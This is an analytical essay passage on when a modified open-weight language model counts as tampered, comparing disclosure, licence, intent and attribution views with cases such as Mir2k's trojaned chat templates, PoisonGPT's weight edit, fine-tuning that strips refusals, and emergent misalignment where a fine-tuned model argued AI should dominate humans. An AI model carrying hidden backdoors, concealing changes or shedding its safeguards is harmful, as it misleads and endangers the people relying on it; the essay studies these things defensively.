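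A natural reply is to extend the duty of disclosure to what the publisher should have measured. It is hard to say what that includes, since nobody can test for everything. At a minimum, it should include whatever the publisher advertises about the release and any behaviour the publisher set out to change.

Perplexity's experience with R1 1776 is a good test of this. The company already had test questions for the behaviour it advertised. If it had run them on the quantized version in its paid service, it would very likely have noticed the refusals that Rager and colleagues later found. It is therefore fair to say it should have checked.

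The duty is much weaker for a hobbyist who shrinks someone else's model and promises only a smaller file. Requiring a full evaluation would end a lot of useful volunteer work. But the hobbyist can easily write "I have not tested this model's answers", which is also a disclosure and lets users decide whether to test it themselves.

The reply explains what publishers owe their users better than it explains tampering. If inadequate testing is enough to make a release tampered, the word covers Perplexity's mistake as well as Mir2k's trojan, and probably a large share of the models on Hugging Face. It is more useful to say that Perplexity's service was mislabelled for a while and to keep "tampered" for cases where someone knew about the problem, or suspected it and avoided testing so that they could deny knowing. This definition excludes publishers who were merely careless, which may not satisfy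 a user harmed by the wrong dose.

On this view, a release can also become tampered without any further change to its files, if the publisher learns about a change after the release and conceals it. If Perplexity had heard about the refusals and kept selling the same version without telling anyone, it would have been concealing a known defect from then on.

### Silent revisions under the same name

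More often the files change while the name stays the same. Mir2k uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November with clean chat templates, and replaced the templates in both on 26 November. If someone had inspected a model's template on the 25th and recommended the model to a colleague, the colleague who downloaded it on the 27th would have received a different template.

Accounts differ on what the early versions contained. 黃 describes them as completely clean. Düzgün, whose analysis is the original source, says the trojan was in the files from the start and the later update added only the instructions to trigger it. People who downloaded a model before the 26th therefore have the trojan on their disks without those instructions, as ThreatRoundup also notes.

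The definition misses those early copies. Programs that run GGUF models ignore anything after the weights, so the early copies behaved exactly as they would have without the trojan, and there was no change in behaviour to disclose. Users would still want to know about the trojan. The definition should therefore cover anything that the publisher knows is in the release and that users would want to know about, even if it does not yet affect the model's answers.

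Honest publishers also revise their models, for example to repair a faulty chat template or replace a quantized file with a better one. Even an improvement can cause trouble for someone who relied on the old version. If a hospital spends a month checking a model's summaries, its results apply only to the version it checked, and it may be running a different one by the time it finishes.

Hugging Face keeps a public history of every saved version of a repository, but publishers can still revise a model silently. The history mostly shows that a file changed and when. For a GGUF file of several gigabytes, it doesn't show what the change did to the model, and few readers will check it. Mir2k's update was still concealed even though the history recorded its date. Publishers need to describe each revision in words and keep the model card up to date, since a change to the model can make an unedited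 card false.

Users can partly protect themselves. KIberblick recommends that teams record the commit and SHA-256 hash of the version they have checked, share exactly that file, and check every new version again. This would have kept Mir2k's trigger from anyone who had settled on an early version, but not the trojan. A recorded hash also doesn't help when the malicious part is on another site, as in the Open-OSS attack.

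Automatic scanning offers limited protection. KIberblick reports that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, and a nine-billion-parameter model, like one of Mir2k's, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter.

The concealment view is harshest when applied to honest revisions. If a publisher fixes a chat template and forgets to mention it, the publisher knows about the change and the hospital would certainly want to know, so the definition, taken literally, makes this a tampered release. Defenders could reasonably say that forgetting to mention a change isn't the same as withholding it. But applying that distinction requires knowing why the publisher didn't mention the change, which an upload history can't show.

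## The view that the original developer's terms decide

On this view, the original developer's terms decide whether a derivative is legitimate. Developers release weights on conditions, so someone who breaks those conditions publishes the derivative without permission, even if they label it honestly. Much of the view's appeal is that anyone can read a licence without knowing what the publisher was thinking.

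The case for this view is partly about fairness. A company doesn't have to give away a model that was expensive to train. If it agreed to do so only if people left the safety training in place, a publisher who strips out that training does so without the company's permission. Cautious developers may also release fewer models if publishers can ignore their conditions.

How well the view works depends on what the terms forbid, which varies a lot between developers and even between versions of one developer's licence.

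### Forbidding a use and forbidding a modification

Some terms forbid certain uses of a model, such as writing malware. Others forbid certain changes to the model, regardless of how it is then used. Suppose a novelist removes a model's refusals so that it will write a convincing murderer, and never uses it for anything illegal. The novelist has broken a ban on removing safeguards but probably not a ban on harmful uses. A fraudster can break a ban on harmful uses without changing the model, for example by prompting it to write scam emails.

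Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* is almost entirely about uses, such as violence, malware and unlicensed medical practice. It has no clause on removing safeguards. Its use clauses can still be strict. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electricity company that wants to use Llama to help manage a city's grid, which the policy forbids even with government certification.

Developers also have a reason to forbid the modification itself. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), many developers say they train models on human feedback to make outputs that violate their policies less likely. A model's refusals are therefore one way of enforcing the policy. Removing them leaves the ban on malware in force but makes it easier to violate. Developers can also see a modified model on a public hub, whereas Meta, for example, cannot see what people ask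 a model they run themselves.

By the time it released Llama 3.2, Meta had added a safeguards clause to its *Use Policy*. The clause forbids intentionally removing or getting around "usage restrictions or other safety measures", as well as switching on functions that Meta has disabled. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same wording. That policy is part of the Llama 4 licence, which Meta includes in full on the model's Hugging Face page, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*. Anyone who distributes a derivative has to include a copy of the licence.

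Meta's page for Llama 4 Scout lists fine-tuning under the heading "Safeguards", so Meta evidently considers refusals "safety measures", though a publisher could dispute this because they are only a tendency of the weights. Meta also has the more natural reading of the clause, because removal is one of the items in a list of ways to violate the law or other people's rights, though the publisher could point out that removing refusals isn't generally illegal.

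Google's wording is harder to apply. The *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) covers versions of Gemma before Gemma 4 and incorporates the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". A filter is usually a separate program that checks the text going into or out of a model. If Google meant only that, someone who edits refusals out of the weights hasn't circumvented a filter, although anyone who then uses the model for scams has still broken the policy.

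### How NVIDIA's wording changed

NVIDIA releases AI models and has changed its position on safeguards more than once. The June 2024 version of its Open Model License (NVIDIA, 2024) had no clause on removing safeguards. It prohibited unlawful uses and encouraged people to take reasonable steps against harm.

In April 2025, NVIDIA (2025) added a licence term that automatically ends people's rights if they "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a safety guardrail in the model. In its October revision, NVIDIA (2025) made an exception for anyone who adds a "substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". In April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) published a new Open Model Agreement with no guardrail clause and no acceptable-use policy. Its grant of rights is irrevocable, although people who bring certain lawsuits over the model still lose their licence.

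NVIDIA's April 2025 wording was strict. Unlike Meta's, it also covered unintentional acts, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident. A hospital that trained an NVIDIA model on its own notes could have reduced the "efficacy" of a guardrail without knowing it. Because the rights ended automatically, the hospital could then have lost its licence without either it or NVIDIA noticing. Under the Llama 4 licence, such an accident wouldn't break the clause on safety measures, and even a breach would end the licence only if Meta chose to terminate it.

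NVIDIA has used yet another licence, version 1.1 of OpenMDW, for some newer models, including *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026), released in August. Anyone checking whether a derivative of an NVIDIA model is in breach therefore has to find out which terms came with the base model.

### The same edit under different terms

Many other open-weight models use the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, both permissive software licences that predate large language models. They allow people to use, change and republish the work for any purpose as long as they keep certain notices. Neither has an acceptable-use policy or a rule about safeguards.

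Some of the developers with the most restrictive terms have moved to these licences. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0, and Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says developers can now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Meta's new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, is also licensed under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

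Suppose someone removes the refusals from several models by the same method, describes the change accurately, and includes every notice the licences require. The table shows whether the removal itself would break each model's terms.

| Base model and its terms | Does removing the refusals break the terms? |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Not in itself, though Meta could argue that the publisher is facilitating harmful uses |
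| Llama 4 | Yes, if the removal was intentional |
| Earlier Gemma models, under the Gemma terms | Unclear, because it depends on what counts as a safety filter |
| NVIDIA model, April 2025 licence | Yes, and the publisher's rights end automatically |
| NVIDIA model, October 2025 licence | Yes, unless the publisher puts in a substantially similar guardrail |
| NVIDIA model, April 2026 agreement | No |
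| Gemma 4 or Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0 | No |

The edit, the label and the resulting behaviour could be much the same in every row. Even for a single file, the terms can depend on where someone gets it. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash*, a catalogue page for a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, lists the MIT licence as additional information but puts downloads from the catalogue under NVIDIA's own agreement. Both sets of terms are permissive, so the difference matters little here. With stricter terms, a copy from one site could be in breach while an identical copy from another was not.

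This view also lets developers decide which changes are acceptable, whatever their reasons. If DeepSeek had released R1 with a clause like Meta's, which prohibits enabling functionality the developer has disabled, R1 1776 would have breached it, because Perplexity set out to restore answers that R1 avoided. Few people outside DeepSeek would have thought worse of the release for that.

### Why a breach is not the same as tampering

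A breach of licence is a matter between a developer and a publisher. If a tampered release is one that wrongs the people who rely on it, those people may have no stake in a licence dispute.

Researchers and public bodies whose plans would break the Llama terms can ask Meta for permission, which it considers case by case. Two university laboratories could remove Llama 4's refusals in the same way and publish identical files with identical, honest model cards. If Meta had given permission to only one of them, the other would be in breach, even though no test could tell the files apart and people who downloaded its version would be no worse off.

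Some conditions have even less to do with users. For models that handle images as well as text, Meta does not grant the Llama 4 licence to individuals who live in the European Union or companies based there. A hobbyist in Lyon therefore has no licence to publish a careful French fine-tune of Llama 4 Scout, though one in Geneva does. It would be absurd to call the Lyon release tampered for that reason.

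Defenders of this view can answer that only conditions about safety count. That is sensible, but someone then has to judge which conditions are about safety and why they matter. The view was attractive because it seemed to make such judgements unnecessary.

The view also misses some of the clearest cases of tampering. Suppose someone edits a false drug dose into an MIT-licensed model, keeps the copyright notice and doesn't disclose the edit. They may have committed fraud but have complied with the licence. Since a release can be tampered without any breach, defenders of the view can claim only that a breach is enough to make a release tampered.

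The best argument for this view is that the developer's terms could protect people who never download a model. If a scammer uses a safety-removed derivative to write to a pensioner, an accurate model card doesn't help the pensioner, but the developer's conditions might. Google requires anyone who distributes an earlier Gemma model or its derivatives to include the use restrictions as "an enforceable provision" of their own terms and to tell recipients about them. These requirements are meant to keep the restrictions in force each time the model is redistributed, so that outsiders are protected at every step.

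This is a good reason to think that publishers owe something to people other than their users. But whether a release breaches the original developer's terms is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The scammer might find a safety-removed Llama 3 as useful as a safety-removed Llama 4, though only the Llama 4 version clearly breaks a rule about safeguards. To protect the pensioner, it makes more sense to ask what the model will help people do.

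Some terms do protect users directly. Meta's policies for Llama 3 and Llama 4 require a publisher to disclose "any known dangers of your AI system" to end users, and NVIDIA's Community Model License forbids misrepresenting who made its models. Breaking these rules wrongs the people who rely on a release, but only because the rules require honesty about dangers and authorship. The publisher of an MIT-licensed derivative owes its users the same honesty.

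A breach can also hurt a user. Suppose a company builds a product on a derivative of an NVIDIA model without knowing that the publisher lost its rights by removing a guardrail. The publisher may have had no right to distribute the model, so the company's right to use it is uncertain, and it might have to rebuild the product. The company has good reason to feel misled, but its complaint is about concealment, because a sentence on the model card about the licence problem would have let it choose another model.

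### Whether the terms bind later recipients

The discussion so far assumes that the terms are legally binding. They may not be, first because copyright may not cover weights. In the United States, copyright protects original works by human authors. Engineers choose the data and write the training code, but a program then sets the weights, which are billions of numbers that no person picked. A developer could argue that the engineers' choices shaped the weights enough to make them the engineers' work, and no well-known court decision has settled the point.

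The licences describe the rights in model weights differently. NVIDIA defines what it licenses as a "work of authorship" and includes learnt weights in the definition. Meta more carefully licenses whatever "intellectual property or other rights" it owns in the Llama materials, without claiming that any particular right exists. Neither wording can create a copyright that the law doesn't recognize. Other rights might apply in some places. European Union law, for example, protects databases that took a substantial investment to make, but it is unclear whether weights are a database in that sense.

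Whether copyright covers model weights matters because copyright restricts everyone, including people who have never heard of the licence, while a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it. If weights have no copyright, the developer has to show that a particular publisher accepted the terms.

It is fairly easy to show that people agreed to the terms if they got the weights from the developer. On Hugging Face, Meta asks for their legal name, date of birth and organization, and they must accept the licence before they can download Llama 4. It is much harder to show agreement by someone who downloads a derivative from another account, since they click nothing and may never see the licence. Meta and Google both state that using the model counts as agreement, and Google's definition of Gemma applies "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". American courts are generally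 less willing to enforce such terms against people who had no clear notice of them.

Google tries to solve this by requiring each distributor to bind the next one to the terms. The requirement works only as long as every distributor complies. If one leaves out the terms, it is in breach, but Google may be unable to show that later recipients agreed to them.

A defender of the view could say that legitimacy doesn't depend on what a court would enforce. Someone who clicked "I Accept" and then removed Llama 4's refusals has broken a promise, even if Meta would lose in court. That seems right, but the argument doesn't apply to someone who never promised Meta anything and later merges the stripped model with another.

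There is no well-known case of a developer suing someone for publishing a derivative with its safeguards removed. Meta gives an address for reporting violations, and Meta and Google can end a publisher's licence and demand that the publisher delete the model, but this would not remove copies that other people had already downloaded. Google also reserves the right to restrict use of the earlier Gemma models "remotely or otherwise", though it is hard to see how it could restrict a file on someone's own computer. A developer that gave the weights away might also struggle to prove that a breach had cost it money.

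Hugging Face openly hosts thousands of "uncensored" models, so many publishers evidently aren't deterred by fear of legal action. This doesn't show that developers have given up enforcing their terms. Some of those models may be built on permissively licensed models, which leaves nothing to enforce, and a developer can privately ask a publisher to take a model down.

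## The view that intent decides

On this view, a release is tampered only if someone changed it to deceive or harm its users. A hospital that accidentally weakens a model's refusals may have broken a licence, but it hasn't tampered with the model.

Ordinary usage supports this view. A laboratory technician who drops a blood sample and one who swaps it to protect a friend both make the sample useless as evidence, but people would say that only the second tampered with it.

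Suppose three people publish identical copies of a model that recommends ten times the safe dose of a common painkiller. One wants to hurt patients, one is studying whether hospitals test what they download, and one trained the model on a dataset with a misplaced decimal point. Most people would call the first release an attack and the third a mistake, and they would probably disagree about the second. Since the files are identical, only the publishers' reasons can explain the different judgments.

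The view also clears the publisher who repairs a chat template and forgets to mention it, since that publisher didn't mean to mislead anyone.

### How security organizations define a poisoned model

Security specialists usually write about "poisoned" models, and their definitions differ on whether there has to be a poisoner.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from an American non-profit research organization, defines a poisoned model as one whose weights adversaries have manipulated to change its behaviour or performance. They may edit the weights directly, train on poisoned data or fine-tune the model further, and the change may affect only certain topics or facts. Only the word "adversaries" separates such an attack from ordinary work. If the entry referred to "people" instead, it would cover nearly every derivative on Hugging Face, including R1 1776, which Perplexity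 fine-tuned to change its answers on particular topics.

The same is true of the entry MITRE added in July 2026 for altered chat templates, and of its *Publish Poisoned Models*, which covers adversaries who put a poisoned version of an open model in a public repository. MITRE labels Huynh and Hardouin's PoisonGPT demonstration an "exercise", though it breaks the work into seven attack techniques.

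*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also requires an adversary. It defines poisoning as an adversary's interference with a model during training, and explicitly excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary.

Their glossary separately defines "fine-tuning circumvention" as fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals or other safety measures. The definition describes only the act, so it would cover a novelist who removes them to write a more convincing murderer. In the main text, however, they treat it as an attack, and they describe attacks that enable misuse as deliberate attempts to get around restrictions imposed by the system's owner. It is unclear who that owner is when the novelist runs a downloaded copy at home.

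OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, is less strict in its list of risks for language-model applications. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* says that poisoning occurs when data "is manipulated to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors, or biases", without specifying who manipulates it. The words "to introduce" suggest a purpose, but the examples include unverified training data and users who unknowingly submit confidential information, neither of which needs an attacker.

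OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* comes closest to describing only the artifact. It identifies vulnerable models by their contents, such as hidden biases and backdoors that a repository's safety evaluations have missed. It also calls direct edits with ROME, the method behind PoisonGPT, "model tampering", whatever the editor's purpose.

OWASP replaced its 2025 list in August 2026. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the software security company Invicti, the new poisoning entry "absorbs fine-tuning subversion". "Subversion" sounds deliberate, but the word may be Invicti's rather than OWASP's.

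These definitions support the intent view less than they seem to. MITRE and NIST catalogue attacks so that defenders can prepare for them. That is a good reason to leave out accidents, but it doesn't show that accidents can't wrong anyone. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design and implementation flaws cause failures too.

### Intent to change, to conceal and to harm

A publisher can intend three different things, and the view is only plausible for some of them:

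- Intent to change behaviour: the publisher wants the model to act differently from its base.
- Intent to conceal the change: the publisher wants users not to know about it.
- Intent to harm: the publisher wants someone to be worse off.

| Release | Meant to change behaviour? | Meant to conceal the change? | Meant to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | Yes | No | No |
| Openly labelled safety-removed model | Yes | No | Not usually |
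| PoisonGPT | Yes | Yes, for a demonstration | No |
| Mir2k's files with a trojan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model openly sold to criminals | Yes | No | Yes, but not its buyers |
| Legal fine-tune that accidentally refuses less | Yes, but not in this way | No | No |

Intent to change a model's behaviour can't be enough to make a release tampered, because almost everyone who fine-tunes a model has that intent. Someone who publishes a model openly labelled as having its safeguards removed has it too, and wants people to know about the change because that is why they download the model.

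MITRE's classification fits this view. It lists "uncensored" models among the tools an adversary might obtain, separately from poisoned models. The adversary in that entry is whoever downloads the model, and the publisher may be innocent. MITRE notes that people also build uncensored models for defensive security work, and that criminals can then abuse those models.

The same entry mentions models that their makers design and advertise for malicious use. The seller of a model for writing scam emails intends harm, so the release would count as tampered if any harmful intent were enough. That seems wrong, because the scammers who buy the model get what the seller promised. Defenders of the view can avoid this result by counting only intent to deceive or harm the people who rely on the release. The scam model is still vile, and there are other grounds for acting against it.

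Intent to harm doesn't seem necessary for tampering either. A publisher might edit a popular model to steer people away from crash diets, and keep the edit secret because the advice works better if it appears neutral. The publisher means well, and some users may be healthier as a result. They could still reasonably object to being steered without their knowledge, and "tampered" seems a fair word for what happened to the model.

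The intent view therefore depends mostly on intent to conceal, which makes it similar to the concealment view. The difference is that the intent view requires publishers to have kept quiet on purpose.

### Safety loss that nobody intended

Publishers can weaken a model's safety training without trying to. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models that normally refused harmful requests, Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on a handful of harmful examples undid much of the safety training. Training on ordinary instruction-following data had a smaller effect, but it still made both models comply with more harmful requests. One likely reason is that such data consists almost entirely of helpful answers and contains very few refusals.

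Microsoft (2026) treats it as established that fine-tuning after deployment can readily undo safety training. Experiments have also found that a small DeepSeek-R1 model became less safe after training on cybersecurity data that imitates malicious material. This matters for honest publishers because a company that wants a model to explain phishing has good reason to train it on examples of phishing.

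In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger side effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. Although the training data was only about code, the resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions about unrelated subjects, including dangerous advice and arguments that AI should dominate humans.

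They also trained a comparison model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. That model did not develop the broad bad behaviour, so the insecure code alone was not the cause, and the context of the requests mattered. The fine-tuned GPT-4o still gave many acceptable answers, and the effect was much weaker in some other models. But the experiment shows that a publisher can get exactly the narrow change it chose and also another that nothing in the training data described.

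The intent view gives a sensible answer when the publisher is innocent. If a law firm fine-tunes a model on contracts, publishes it and never learns that the model now refuses fewer requests, calling the release tampered would accuse the firm of something it didn't do.

The answer is less clear when the publisher intended the insecure code. Suppose someone secretly trains a coding model to leave security holes, hoping to exploit them later, and the model also starts giving dangerous medical advice. The publisher didn't intend the medical advice, but few people would accept that as an excuse, just as they wouldn't excuse an arsonist who meant to burn only the garage. The release is tampered because of the insecure code, and it seems fair to hold the publisher responsible for the medical advice too.

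Research like this also makes ignorance a weaker excuse. In early 2023, a company that fine-tuned a chatbot for children could plausibly say it had no idea that this might weaken the chatbot's refusals. That is harder to say now that the risk is well known. The company may still not intend any harm, but lawyers would call it negligent if it should have noticed the risk and reckless if it noticed and went ahead anyway. The intent view has no obvious place for recklessness, although deliberately avoiding tests comes close to intending to conceal.

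### Users can't see motives

A patient who takes ten times the safe dose suffers the same harm whether the publisher meant to kill, was doing research or made a typing error. The hospital can't tell which, because the file is identical in all three cases. If users need the word "tampered" to warn them about a release, a definition that depends on the publisher's motives is useless to them when they most need it.

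Technical analysis only partly helps. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that, without some assumption about the attack, backdoors in training data are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features. One method assumes that a backdoor creates the strongest feature in the data and looks for the examples responsible. An investigator using it has to suspect an attack and guess something about its form before the analysis can find one. Most people who download a derivative are in a worse position, because they have the weights but not the training data.

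The files are better evidence of some intentions than of others. Intent to change behaviour is often the easiest to establish. Subtracting GPT-J-6B's weights from PoisonGPT's would leave essentially nothing except ROME's rank-one correction to a single matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely leaves such a pattern, so finding one would be strong evidence that somebody chose a specific thing to alter. It wouldn't show why, because the same method can correct an outdated fact.

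Intent to conceal is harder to show, but comparing the model card with the files can help. The fake checksum function in the Open-OSS script is also very unlikely to be a mistake. A false fact in the weights is much more ambiguous, because the publisher can blame bad data. Evidence of intent to harm usually has to come from outside the release, such as from messages or the publisher's use of stolen passwords.

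Judging a release by intent gives attackers an incentive to make their changes look like accidents. If a hub had to prove intent before it could act, the most careful attackers would keep their models online the longest.

### Blame and removal

Defenders of the intent view can reply that removing a release and blaming its publisher are separate decisions. A shop that learns there is glass in a batch of jam takes the jars off the shelf before finding out how the glass got there. The police need to know whether someone put it there to decide whether to prosecute anyone. A hub can likewise take down the painkiller model because of what it recommends, then find out whether the publisher was malicious.

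The two decisions also need different amounts of evidence. A hub that removes a harmless model by mistake can restore it the next day, with some disruption to the people who were using it. A public accusation of fraud or a criminal conviction is much harder to undo, so it makes sense to demand good evidence of intent first.

Intent also affects how a hub should treat the rest of a publisher's uploads, even when it doesn't affect whether the hub should remove the one in question. A publisher who made an honest mistake will probably fix the model when someone points it out, while an attacker will probably upload another under a new name. If HiddenLayer had found only a broken installation script, it would have had little reason to search for related repositories. It found an attack, so a search made sense, and the search turned up the six repositories from anthfu.

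This reply is convincing about blame, but if a hub can remove the painkiller model without knowing why anyone made it, users need to be warned only that the model is dangerous. Calling it "tampered" also accuses the publisher. On the intent view, people should use that word only when they can support the accusation, and otherwise call a dangerous model "unsafe" or "defective". Those words are less satisfying, but they are enough for a hospital to decide to delete the file.

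## How software separated forks from trojanized copies

Programmers were publishing modified copies of each other's work decades before anyone could download a language model, so software offers older cases for testing the four criteria. Open-source software comes with its source code, the text that programmers write, and anyone may change and redistribute it. A fork is a separate version that other people develop from a copy of that code. A trojanized copy passes for the original program and usually works like it, but someone has added malicious code.

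Open-source programmers generally accept a fork, or modified copy, as legitimate if the licence allows it and its makers don't pass it off as the original.

### What licences require of a modified copy

*zlib License* (Gailly and Adler, 2024), which covers a widely used compression library, has the simplest rules. Anyone may alter and redistribute zlib, even commercially, but nobody may misrepresent where it came from. Anyone who changes the source code must plainly mark their version as altered, and that version "must not be misrepresented as being the original software".

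Section 5 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (GPLv3, 2007) requires a modified program to carry "prominent notices stating that you modified it, and giving a relevant date". Section 7 lets people who contribute code add terms that forbid others to misrepresent the code's origin, require them to mark modified versions as different, or withhold the right to use a trademark.

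The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists the conditions a licence must meet to count as open source. Under clause 4, a licence must let people distribute software built from modified code, but it may require them to use "a different name or version number". It may also require them to publish their changes as patch files, which list the changes separately and leave the original code unchanged.

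The LaTeX Project Public License (LPPL), which comes from the maintainers of the typesetting system LaTeX, is the most demanding. If a modified component could replace the original, it must identify itself on screen as modified wherever the original would identify itself (LaTeX Project, 2008). The publisher must also describe the changes, avoid implying that the original authors will support the new version, and either supply an unmodified copy or explain where to get one. Renaming has not been compulsory since version 1.3, though a reply in TUG's *Question about LPPL version 1.3* (2011), an exchange on a mailing list for TeX users, strongly recommends it.

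| | Marking a modified version | Describing the changes | Changing the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib licence | Required for source code | Not required | Not required |
| GPLv3 | Required, with a date | Not required | Not required, but authors can withhold trademark rights |
| Open Source Definition | A licence may require a new version number | A licence may require patch files | A licence may require it |
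| LPPL | Required, on screen where the original identifies itself | Required | Recommended |

The reasons behind these rules mostly support the attribution view. The Free Software Foundation wants modified versions marked so that nobody blames earlier authors for later problems. The Open Source Initiative's *Integrity of source code?* quotes a similar explanation from Bruce Perens, who helped write the guidelines on which the Open Source Definition is based. He said some authors feared that other programmers' changes would be mistaken for their own work and hurt their reputations. The Open Source Initiative adds that users have a right to know who is responsible for their software. The LPPL's requirement to describe the changes is the only rule that clearly fits the concealment view.

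The Open Source Definition gives less support to the terms view. Clause 6 forbids licences from restricting what people use a program for. A developer can still insist on honest labelling, but a licence with acceptable-use terms, like Meta's for Llama, doesn't meet the definition.

None of these rules limits what a modification may do. Someone could add a backdoor to zlib, mark the source code as altered, publish it under their own name and comply with the licence. A notice of alteration can still be useful, even without details, because people can usually find out what changed. Under GPLv3, anyone who distributes a compiled program must also make its source code available, so readers can compare it with the original. The Open Source Definition also rules out deliberately obscured source code, which would defeat the comparison.

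### How Firefox became Iceweasel

The best-known dispute over an honest modification was about the web browser Firefox. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system, distributed its own build of Firefox. Mozilla, which makes the browser, let anyone modify the code but controlled the name and logo as trademarks.

*The end of the Iceweasel Age* (Willis, 2016) traces the dispute to 2004. Mozilla's policy then let distributors use the Firefox logo only if they left certain things unchanged, including the search engines, extensions and folder structure, and got Mozilla's approval for other changes. Debian had to change Firefox to connect it to its own system for installing and updating software. It also added security fixes to old versions, because it supported each stable release for about two years, much longer than Mozilla supported a version of Firefox.

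Branden Robinson, then Debian's leader, argued that a special agreement between Mozilla and Debian would break the project's guidelines, which reject rights granted to Debian alone. People who built their own systems from Debian would not have inherited the permission.

In 2006 Mike Connor of Mozilla told Debian's developers that they had to submit their changes to Firefox if they wanted to keep using its trademark. He said Red Hat and Novell, which had their own versions of Linux, had already done so. Connor also objected to Debian using the name without the logo, whose licence Debian considered too restrictive. "Either use the trademarked logos and name together or don't," he wrote, according to InternetNews' *Firefox Not Really Free?*. Eric Dorland, who maintained Debian's Firefox package, asked to wait until after the next release. Connor refused, so Debian renamed the browser Iceweasel.

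The dispute ended in 2016, after Mozilla had loosened its trademark policy and begun to support some versions of Firefox for longer. Sylvestre Ledru of Mozilla proposed restoring the name and reported that Mozilla had found no harm to the product's quality from Debian's changes. Willis notes that Debian also worried about whether this was a special favour. Connor (2016), in *Bug#815006*, replied that it wasn't an exception, because Mozilla had always tried to permit modifications that don't hurt users' security, privacy or expectations of how Firefox behaves. On 10 March, the Debian packager announced in *RIP Iceweasel, 13 Nov 2006* (2016) that Firefox was back in Debian's development version. Debian's stable release followed later that year, and the email program Thunderbird, which Debian had renamed Icedove, got its name back in 2017.

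Willis describes Iceweasel as Firefox rebuilt with minimal changes, mainly to remove the branding, so strictly speaking it was hardly a fork. Debian's users got much the same browser before, during and after the dispute, and nobody had reason to call any of these versions trojanized. The early version had unapproved changes under Mozilla's trademark, but Debian developed it in public and users knew it came from Debian. This is good evidence against treating every breach of a developer's terms as tampering.

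Mozilla controlled the name for the sake of attribution. In an older version of its trademark policy, it wrote that people should always know who they are dealing with and where their software came from, and told others not to imply a connection with Mozilla "either directly or by omission". Connor's account of which modifications were acceptable depended instead on whether a change would matter to users, which is much closer to the concealment view.

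Mozilla's formal rules go well beyond either concern. Its distribution policy requires written permission from Mozilla before anyone adds a bookmark or changes the default home page in a copy still called Firefox. A trademark owner can easily apply a rule like this because nobody has to judge how much a change matters, but one extra bookmark is not a good reason to call a browser tampered with. Some model licences also have rules about names.

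### Copies that kept the name and hid the change

In 2015 someone altered Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone and Mac apps, and uploaded the altered copy to a file-sharing service run by the Chinese company Baidu. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* reports that the attacker added a file of compiled malicious code to the Xcode installer and exploited the default locations where Xcode looks for system files. When developers built an app with this copy, Xcode included the malicious code in the app, even though the developers' source code was clean.

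MacRumors' *What You Need to Know About iOS Malware XcodeGhost* (2015) explains that developers unknowingly distributed apps infected with XcodeGhost through Apple's App Store. Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* reports more than 39 infected apps, including versions of the messaging app WeChat, and estimates that they could affect hundreds of millions of users. That estimate reflects the apps' popularity and doesn't measure how many people lost data or money.

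The altered Xcode fails nearly every test. It passed for Apple's product, hid a change that any developer would want to know about, and can't plausibly have been an accident. Because it fails on so many criteria at once, we can't use it to tell which one matters most.

The infected version of WeChat is more informative because Tencent made the app and published it under its own name, evidently without knowing about the malicious code. Tencent meant no harm, but users still received a program that an outsider had secretly altered. As with the volunteer who unknowingly quantizes a booby-trapped model, the concealment and intent views can explain this case only if they cover the person who made the change as well as the publisher.

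A less sinister dispute, also in 2015, involved the Windows version of the image editor GIMP. Its maintainer had stopped using SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source projects, partly because of misleading advertisements. SourceForge considered the project's old page abandoned, took it over, and wrapped the GIMP installer in another that offered unrelated commercial software. After GIMP's developers protested, SourceForge soon promised to make such offers only with a project's consent.

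SourceForge's GIMP installer displayed the offers and let people decline them, so "hidden change" doesn't describe the case well. The licence is also not enough to decide it, because the GPL allows people to distribute a program together with separate, independent ones. The case supports the attribution view because the strongest complaint was that the page looked like the GIMP project's own, and people would reasonably have thought that GIMP's developers had approved the offers.

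The GIMP case also shows why it matters how someone takes over a project. The LaTeX Project Public License (LPPL), which doesn't apply to GIMP, has a procedure for taking over unmaintained work. The new maintainer must first try to find the current maintainer and the copyright holder. If that fails, they must announce their plan publicly and wait three months for objections. SourceForge would have had trouble meeting that standard, because GIMP's Windows maintainer was still publishing new versions elsewhere.

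Attackers often trojanized Android apps. They downloaded a popular app, unpacked it, added malicious code, repackaged it and uploaded it to an app store. In *Dissecting Android Malware* (2012), Yajin Zhou and Xuxian Jiang examined 1,260 malware samples and classed 1,083 of them, or 86%, as repackaged versions of legitimate apps.

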